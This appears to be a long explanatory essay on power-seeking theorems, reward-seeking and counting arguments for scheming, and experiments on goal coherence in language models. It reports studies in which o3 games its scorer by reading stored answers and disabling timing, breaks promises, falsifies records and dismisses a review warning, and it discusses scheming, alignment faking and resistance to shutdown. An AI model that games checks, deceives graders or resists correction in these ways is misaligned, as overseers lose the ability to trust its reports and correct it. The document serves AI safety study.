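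In this model, an agent that is switched off can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. If there were 1,000 other end states and each state's value were set at random, dying at once would be best for only about one reward function in 1,001. They conclude that agents that optimize their long-run average reward will tend to avoid being switched off.

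However, the action that gives an agent more power is not always the best one. In one of the paper's environments, an agent chooses between two routes. The first can lead to any of three end states, and the second to only two of them. The first route gives more power, but it is a longer way to reach the two shared states. It is therefore the best choice only when the agent's goal favors the third state, which happens for a third of random goals.

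### Removing the idealisations

The robot chooses perfectly, knows every path, cares only about the distant future and has a random goal. Changing these assumptions one at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the example | Chance that the robot turns right |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| It makes the wrong first move one time in five | 65% |
| It has not discovered C and D | 50% |
| It cares only about the very next state, and the junction has a random value too | 50% |
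| Developers make A its favourite four times in five, and its goal is random otherwise | 15% |

An agent's occasional mistakes have little effect on the prediction, but its ignorance can reverse it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two end states on the left and three on the right, where reaching two of the three requires choosing one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If the end states are given random values, a perfect agent goes right three-fifths of the time. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden states, so it goes left two-thirds of the time. Which path gives an agent more power therefore depends on what the agent is able to do.

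Dropping the assumption that the goal is random makes the biggest difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

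The theorems assume that rewards depend only on states, but an agent can also care about how it acts. One critic of arguments from decision theory imagines an AI that receives the maximum reward for copying a skilled trader when the trade is legal, and for making no trade when it is illegal. This AI maximises its reward perfectly but gains nothing by breaking the law. The critic concedes that such an AI may be harder to train, because a developer can see each day's profit immediately, while courts take much longer to decide what was legal.

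### Turner's extension and his later view

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision rule "retargetable" if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. In one of their examples, a rule reads a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. Five of the six settings lead to B, although the rule has no goals and does no planning. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the paper's result does not apply to it. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers rules that range from optimal to random, and warns that highly retargetable training methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

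This extension makes the result much more general, but it relies just as heavily on counting. It describes what happens under most settings, while a developer uses only the one they choose. If they have set the number to 1, it does not matter that the other five settings lead to B.

Turner now regards both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems because he had accepted the common idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. The proofs are still valid, but he now thinks that reward mainly controls how training changes the network, so a theorem about the best way to earn reward need not describe what the trained network does. He also worried that campaigners in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound theoretical arguments.

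Some philosophers had reached a similar conclusion. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Christian Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Thorstad found nothing in them that strongly supports fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney himself objects that the theorems assume too much about agents' goals and situations. One theorem, for instance, assumes a world divided into regions, with fixed rules for how resources in a region produce more resources. Gallow and Tarsney therefore both start from more general assumptions.

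### What random desires would lead to

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her desires. Every way the world could turn out gets a random value. These values are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Gallow proves that, for any two actions with different expected consequences, such as seizing a power station and doing a dance, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

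This result is compatible with the robot's 75 per cent. The robot has four complete plans, one for each end state. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but three of the four begin with a right turn. Gallow accepts this effect, and finds that Sia will tend to make choices that allow more choices later. The tendency exists whether she commits to a plan at the start or decides again at each step, though its strength may differ.

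He denies that this is a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, up to ten times. Ten of her eleven plans begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to choose any plan, the preference for further choices makes her very likely to risk her life.

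A penalty can also cancel the tendency, as in the billionaire problem. Suppose the robot's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and turning right lowers the value of every outcome there by 0.3. The robot then turns right for only about 45 per cent of goals, even though it still has more options on that side.

Gallow found two other biases. One favours actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain outcome has the value of that outcome, while an action with four equally likely outcomes has their average, which will usually be less extreme. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an action's possible values is proportional to

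√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. The result is 1 for the certain action and 0.5 for the one with four outcomes. When Sia has at least three actions to choose from, the one with the wider spread is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing each of three actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason why it should favour gathering resources, and it may even discourage self-improvement, since Sia cannot be sure what a more intelligent version of herself would do.

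The remaining bias, towards keeping one's present desires, supports Bostrom. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires so that she is certain to choose *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she can pick whichever she prefers. She is therefore comparing one random value with the higher of two others. When all three come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three. Gallow concedes that this might make her resist being switched off by people who want to change her desires.

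He still thinks that most of Bostrom's thesis is false, and that the true parts do not make catastrophe the default outcome. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. Similarly, Sia could be somewhat more likely to kill everyone than to take up gardening, but still unlikely to do either. A future without people might even offer her fewer choices, because other agents often force decisions on us.

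This argument is only partly reassuring. Gallow also proves that if Sia has *n* actions available, and each outcome includes how she brought it about, she chooses any given action with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. That minimum is 12.5 per cent with four actions, which would be alarming if one of them were extermination, but only about one in 524,000 with 20. The minimum therefore depends heavily on what counts as a separate action, and Gallow does not claim to know which decisions a real AI would face.

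One reader thought Gallow had underestimated the value of power in long games, because an agent that gained control early could use it later to achieve most random goals more easily. Gallow answered that plans that begin by gaining power are favoured because there are more of them, but that another bias works against them. He was not confident about which bias was stronger.

### When power predicts behaviour

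Tarsney also assumes ignorance about an agent's goals, but he defends more of the original idea. His agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts the argument that every capable agent must do so. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose from. If one situation offers every lottery in another plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation also allows small improvements in every direction on every lottery in the second, the agent is practically certain to choose it and may accept some risk to reach it.

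This explains why survival is useful. An agent that stays alive can choose to do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it were dead, or it can do something else. Free information is useful for the same reason, since an agent can always ignore it. Money or computing power that helped with every goal would be useful in the strongest sense. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit these definitions, because they usually involve giving something up.

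Simply counting options doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one path gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path lets the agent choose between probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the same outcomes. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the other. Agents with random preferences therefore split evenly between the paths, even though the second has more options.

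Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The other position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, while the others get 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's chance of a good outcome:

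| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants help getting the one good outcome. We cannot predict which position an AI will choose without knowing something about its goals.

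These complications matter less when an agent might gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Whether an agent tries to get it still depends on its chances and on what it already has. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and leaving things alone 0.3. The agent will try if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. If leaving things alone is worth 0.95, it will need a chance above 95 per cent.

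Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over completely, and much less informative about an AI in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. His conclusion depends on a forecast of how capable a single AI will become, which can't be derived from the mathematics. He also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train harmful tendencies out of them.

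An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and peppers, but would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes competitive when people want different things and refuse to give way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that even then, an agent may seek power without destroying its rivals. Countries often seek power this way, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

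### A language model during reinforcement learning

These results are about agents that already have goals. A language model acquires its tendencies during training, so researchers can check whether reinforcement learning makes it more likely to describe plans for gaining power or avoiding control. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) checked this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions, or checkpoints.

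The researchers tested 16 checkpoints. The first came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and the second from direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

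Every checkpoint received the same 76 tasks from a test called InstrumentalEval. Its six subtasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour being tested. A response counted as instrumental if it scored at least 0.5.

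| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| RLVR, final | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate was higher after DPO, peaked early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to harmless and three changed the other way. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the p-value for the overall fall, but the values it gives range from 0.009 to 0.03, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, but the researchers tested only that model's first and last checkpoints.

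The early peak is less certain than the fall. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of them at the final checkpoint but only 55 per cent at step 200, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

Some of the tasks also invite bad behaviour. In one, an AI organising a climate conference must say how it would handle sceptics who might disrupt the event, including any steps that people might not notice. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether harmful wording explained the results. Three features of the wording and their combinations accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and statistically correcting for harmful wording did not change the gap between the first and last checkpoints. But they could not rule out subtler effects of wording. The test also limited response length, so if later checkpoints wrote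 more preliminary reasoning, the judge would have seen less of their final plans.

Alparslan and colleagues warn against using the study as evidence that models trained this way are broadly safe. It covers one family of models, and a low score cannot show that a model has no hidden goal. The model may have become less likely to express such reasoning but still be capable of it. They also note that a model trained with a checker for mathematics or code has little direct reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off, so this training rarely presents a choice like the robot's at the junction.

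The study counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about agents that have real tools and long tasks, such as those behind the hacks of 2026, because a model gains nothing by describing a plan in a test.

### Convergent means in markets, games and biology

Some defenders of instrumental convergence think it is a mistake to judge the idea by current AI models. They argue that people can already see it in markets, games, biology and computer security. Companies with very different products all need money. In many video games, staying alive helps both a player who wants to finish and one who only wants to explore. Turner and colleagues also mention parallels in economics, where economists have found that certain ways of accumulating wealth tend to be optimal, and in biology, where flight evolved separately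 in different groups of animals.

These examples show that different goals can make the same means useful, which Gallow and Tarsney largely accept. The pattern has limits, because a useful ability can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Flying, for example, helps many birds escape predators, but the ancestors of ostriches lost the ability. Competition strengthens the pattern among companies, because a firm that runs out of money usually closes, whatever its owners wanted. An AI that people keep running because it does good work does not face that pressure in the same form.

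Defenders also claim, more boldly, that an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to do what its makers want. They add that if someone did build a useful AI of this kind, someone else could fairly easily build a stronger one that does tend to seek power.

In reply, one critic describes a programming agent that understands that taking over the world might improve its chances of finishing some software. It writes the software anyway, because training has shaped it to write code, not to search for the action most likely to succeed. People work in both ways. Reaching the Moon required careful reasoning about consequences, but experts in established fields often do better by relying on trained judgement than novices do by working everything out. The defender answers that average human behaviour is the wrong guide to the value of reasoning about consequences, which is clearest where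 competition is fierce and success can be enormous.

Both descriptions could be accurate for different AI systems. Extra resources are of little use to an agent that fixes one piece of software on a set budget, but much more useful to one that runs a business for years and keeps whatever it earns. Training on the second kind of task could directly reward accumulating resources, and the agent might then keep accumulating them where they no longer help, just as the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept collecting keys it didn't need.

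## Reward-seekers and goals drawn at random

The power-seeking theorems assume that agents have random goals, but a real AI gets its goals from training. To forecast what it will do, we need some idea of which goals its training is likely to produce. Many arguments about AI risk use a shortcut to predict those goals. Some writers assume that an AI trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. Others count the possible goals, find far more harmful ones than harmless ones, and conclude that the AI will probably have a harmful one.

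### An agent that wants reward

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The matching ideal-agent model is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that always picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. If AIXI could seize the machine that issues its rewards, it would set the reward as high as possible and stop anyone from interfering. Writers on AI risk call this wireheading, and some expected it from any very capable system trained by reinforcement learning.

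Alex Turner rejected this forecast in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can't have both. A robot trained to put away rubbish would fit this definition if it preferred pressing its own reward button to tidying up. Turner doubts that training usually produces such agents.

### What reward does in one step

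His objection starts from the rule that changes the network. Suppose a network gives each of two actions a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The scores start out equal, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The network takes one of the actions and earns a reward. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods of this kind, then makes two changes:

- Score of the action taken: add learning rate × reward × (1 − its probability)
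- Score of the other action: subtract learning rate × reward × its probability

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the score of the action taken rises by 0.05 and the other score falls by 0.05. The scores now differ by 0.1, so the probability of repeating the action is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.55, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5.

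Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, and the network may never receive it as an input. On average, the resulting changes to the network raise the reward it earns. In that sense the training procedure maximises reward, but it does not follow that the network is trying to.

A slightly more detailed network shows what training strengthens instead. Suppose two internal signals can add to the score for picking up rubbish. One detects rubbish ahead and has a strength of 1. The other predicts a reward, but has a strength of 0 because this robot has never thought about reward. Training changes the weight on each signal by 0.05 times the signal's strength, so the weight on the rubbish detector rises by 0.05 and the weight on the reward predictor doesn't change. Turner concludes that an agent becomes more interested in reward mainly if thoughts about reward already help to produce its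 actions. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be might become more interested in reward, but someone who is thinking about pizza and friends probably won't.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that training selects networks that earn a lot of reward, and so selects networks that want it. Turner answers that natural selection favoured fitness without producing animals that want fitness. He criticises other people for relying on the evolution analogy, but his own use of it here is legitimate, because one counterexample refutes the general rule that selecting for something produces a desire for it. He adds that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like reaching something red in the earlier example of mazes with red doors.

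Defenders of the reward model can also cite proofs that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, if cocaine were rewarding enough. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so he thinks the theorems do not apply to real agents.

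Turner's argument that an intelligent rubbish-collecting robot would avoid the reward button is less secure. He reasons that pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. This assumes that agents protect their present goals, which is itself a claim about instrumental convergence. He also acknowledges that many people care somewhat about pleasure, and that a few care about it a great deal.

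In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. One critic called this a narrow and largely obsolete class that excludes language models. The critic is wrong about language models, which developers commonly train with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO.

Pretraining causes a bigger problem for Turner's argument. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so its reward predictor might start with a strength of 0.4 instead of 0. Each rewarded action would then raise the weight on that signal by 0.02. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since withdrawn his argument that a desire for reward would have to form before a system knew what reward was.

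### Models that cheat on tests

Language models now exploit their scorers often enough for researchers to study the behavior. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 instead wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and disabled the measurement of its running time. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. On the research tasks, o3 could read the entire scoring program, which may explain part of the difference.

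The model often understood that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When the instructions described the same task as helping scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one similar case among the people who attempted its tasks, although they earned money for high scores.

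These results show that a model can know what its users want and act against it. They are weaker evidence about whether o3 wants reward, because METR gave it none. According to METR, o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over into similar tests. This fits well with Turner's account, which separates such cheating, like the boat-racing program's, from tampering with the reward itself. Turner notes that when Anthropic gave Claude opportunities to rewrite its own reward function in one experiment, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

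### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A habit of cheating and a desire to please the grader (the program that scores a model's work) can produce the same behaviour, but only the desire should make that behaviour change when the model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test intermediate versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training.

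They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

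| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about as often before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. The model then usually kept its promise, even though the leadership wanted the task finished. Following the grader can explain this result, which a general tendency toward dishonesty can't. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

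The documents had to describe two authorities who disagreed, because models otherwise tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They compared four versions of o3 on 14 sets of tasks, using four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader on average, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Its preferences among the other three authorities changed much less, so training had not simply made it more obedient to whatever authority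 it read about.

The method also works on models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. On short programming tasks, information about the grader's preferred style shifted the original version of gpt-oss-120b towards that style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the cheating models followed the grader's style preferences more than the originals did.

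One reason for caution is that the results for o3 come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. When they tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, it mostly identified the right authority. But the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks.

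Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3's written reasoning mentioned graders, rewards and monitoring more and more often during the same stage of training. Successful cheating in the training tasks remained very rare throughout, so the model seems to have learned to think about graders without getting much reward from exploiting them. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model against this representation, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training.

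### How much of Turner's claim survives

Turner's argument about the update rule is still correct. Reward does not automatically become a network's goal, and anyone who predicts that it will has to explain how. His forecast has held up less well for language models. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 gave up finishing its task in about nine runs out of ten. This behaviour nearly fits his definition of a reward optimiser, which prefers reward without finishing the task. This is only one test, and reading so much about honesty may also have made the model more honest.

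Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward from text, including claims that clever AI systems pursue it. He still predicts that standard training will not produce one by itself. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. No result from Højmark and colleagues meets all these conditions. But his original definition did not require interfering with the signal, so a model that always did whatever would score best and never touched the scoring system would have counted as a reward optimiser in 2022 but would not count now.

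One reader doubted that the distinction matters, because a released model normally has no reward signal to seize, and a model that will do anything to look successful is already a problem. Another answered that the distinction should affect how developers prepare. If an AI really wanted reward, protecting the scoring system would become more urgent, and developers could worry less that training had given the AI some unrelated goal.

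Even a model that openly reasons about reward may have another motive. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which o3 was told to produce one kind of number but given a hint that another kind would score better. A late version of o3 followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model did. Even after reading that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint. The researchers could not tell whether it valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

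Safety training changed o3's behaviour a great deal in some tests. In one, according to OpenAI, the late version falsified records in 95.2 per cent of runs and the released model in 0.7 per cent. Written reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, but OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing about them. In another test, where the model had to admit that a coding task was impossible, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

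In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain that these motives are hard to separate because an AI that wants reward, an AI with a collection of useful habits and an AI with an unrelated long-term goal could all behave very well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an AI might seek influence over what happens after its release. Good training scores are consistent with all of these possibilities, and some people try to choose between them by counting.

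### Counting possible goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. For AI, the claim is that the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligent AI will probably have one of the others.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a more specific version in a 2023 report on scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, could motivate this, because the AI can pursue the goal only if it gets through training unchanged. An AI that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs a goal from a much narrower range, so there are many more possible schemers than possible honest AIs.

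We can infer a probability from a count only if we also know how likely each item is. For instance, hardly any of the more than 140 trillion strings of ten letters are English words, but the next ten-letter string in a newspaper will probably be one, because journalists do not pick letters at random.

Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) makes this objection by arguing that if counting were a reliable guide to what training produces, neural networks would never work on examples outside their training data.

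Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to inputs made of ten binary digits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and the training data contains the right answers for a random half of them. Any combination of answers to the other 512 is consistent with that data, so 2⁵¹² functions fit it, and only one of them is right on every input. A function picked at random from this set would get about 256 of the other 512 inputs right, no better than tossing a coin. But when the answers follow a pattern, trained networks often do much better.

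Networks can generalize to unseen inputs because training does not pick functions at random. They tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Suppose, as a rough model, that each extra bit needed to describe a function halves its probability. Naming one of 1,024 inputs as an exception takes ten bits, so a rule with one exception is 1,024 times less likely than the same rule without it. The exception could be any of the 512 unseen inputs, so all the one-exception rules together are half as likely as the plain rule. If the plain rule is correct, a function drawn this way makes about half a mistake, on average, over all 512 unseen inputs. This is far fewer than if every function that fits the data were equally likely, although the number of such functions is the same.

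### Is overfitting a fair comparison?

A commenter replying to Belrose and Pope agreed that the argument is very weak if it treats every goal as equally likely. The commenter also discussed a looser version, where the variety of possible schemers is only a reason to take scheming seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. This version is stronger, but the commenter still considered it weak evidence and agreed with Belrose and Pope that the same kind of reasoning would wrongly predict failure in other areas of deep learning.

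One reader defended the count by pointing to the history of machine learning. Networks can overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, and researchers put a lot of work into finding techniques that prevent this. Their success does not show that people were wrong to expect the problem beforehand. On this view, researchers have not yet found the equivalent techniques for preventing scheming.

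This reply has some force, but it turns the count into a reason to look for a problem, and the count no longer supports an estimate of how likely the problem is. The comparison also leaves out that scheming is harder to detect than overfitting. Developers can detect overfitting because an overfitted network fails on examples kept back from training. A competent schemer would pass such a test because it would try to look trustworthy, so researchers can't improve their techniques against scheming by trial and error in quite the same way.

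### Carlsmith's other arguments

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and wrote that the theoretical arguments about scheming had received far too little attention. He added that they might be wrong, and that he expected experiments to be the most promising source of evidence. But his case for taking scheming seriously does not depend only on a counting argument.

He also describes two ways that training could produce a schemer. Training might happen to give a model a long-term goal, perhaps as a side effect of teaching it to plan. If the model then realised that good behaviour would help it reach that goal, it would score well, and further training would strengthen the goal. Alternatively, a model might still do badly on some tasks because it did not care about them. Giving it a goal that motivated it to do well on everything might be easier than correcting each weakness separately, so gradient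 descent might make that change.

Neither argument requires every goal to be equally likely, so Belrose and Pope's objection does not refute them. They do depend on claims about training that could be false. Carlsmith himself notes, for example, that scheming may not be a good way to gain power, and that training might penalise the extra reasoning that schemers have to do and honest models can skip. The evidence on o3 shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, as a schemer would have to be, but it does not show that a long-term goal motivates that attention.

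### Simple goals and intended goals

Belrose and Pope's objection shows that counting is a bad way to predict what a network will learn, but it doesn't show that the network will learn what its developers intended. In the example with ten binary digits, the network was trained on a random half of the inputs. Suppose it is instead trained only on the 512 inputs whose first two digits are the same, and the intended rule is to answer yes when the first digit is 1. The rule "answer yes when the second digit is 1" is just as simple and fits every training example, but it gives the wrong answer on all of the other 512 inputs. A preference for simple rules doesn't favor the intended rule over this one. The CoinRun agent that ran to the wall instead of the coin was in much the same position.

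A preference for simplicity could even favour the wrong goal. Under the rough model above, a goal that takes five fewer bits to describe is 32 times as likely. "Do whatever scores well" may be simpler than "do what the developers would want if they understood everything you are doing", especially for a model that already has a clear concept of a grader. But ordinary honesty may be simpler than either, since human writing contains so many examples of it. Nobody knows how to measure the description length of a goal inside a real model, so simplicity does not yet support a confident forecast either way.

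Developers can often separate two rules by adding examples on which the rules disagree, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved a few of the coins. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work against reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks on every new example, just as an honest model would. The two behave differently only when the grader makes a mistake, in which case training rewards the model that follows the grader, or when the grader is absent, in which case there is no reward to correct either model.

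## Experiments on whether language models have coherent goals

An expected-utility maximiser applies one fixed scale of value to every choice it makes. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models have anything like this, but they have used the word "coherent" for at least three different things:

- Consistent stated preferences: the model's answers about which outcomes it prefers fit a single ranking.
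- Consistent behaviour across settings: the same preferences guide what the model does in different jobs, conversations and roles.
- Steady pursuit of one task: the model keeps working towards a given result over many steps.

People can have any of these without the others. Someone may rank charities in the same order whenever a pollster asks, yet never give money to any. A builder may work for a year on a house he would never choose to live in. Arguments about power-seeking depend mainly on behaviour, because an AI would have to act on a preference, not just state it, to resist being switched off.

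### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they began with a random selection, then concentrated on pairs that the model seemed to value about equally or that included outcomes it had compared only a few times.

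They then gave each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², to allow for answers that change from one attempt to the next. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) ÷ √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1.2, *y* has 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

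Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the fitted utilities predicted comparisons they had not used in the fitting. The utility function of Rohin Shah's twitching robot would fail this test.

Across 23 models, the larger and more capable ones had more decisive preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

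More capable models also assigned gambles a utility closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes, as the expected-utility formula requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an outcome's utility from a large model's internal state almost as accurately as from its choices. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

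### Objections to the questions

The most disturbing results concern the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of people and fitted a utility curve for each country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. They reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium later ran a similar test in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*.

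The calculation can turn modest differences into large ratios. If two countries have the same slope *a*, their exchange rate is e to the power of (difference in *b* ÷ *a*). A difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of about 10 when *a* is 1, but about 100 when *a* is 0.5. The less a model's answers respond to the number of lives, the more extreme the exchange rate. One reader also pointed out that asking a model which state of the world it prefers is like asking which news would please it more, and that the model might answer differently if its choice had consequences.

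Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of GPT-4o and a smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software records. The resulting utilities stayed highly correlated, so the critics' objection that small changes in wording would alter the preferences is weak, at least for superficial changes.

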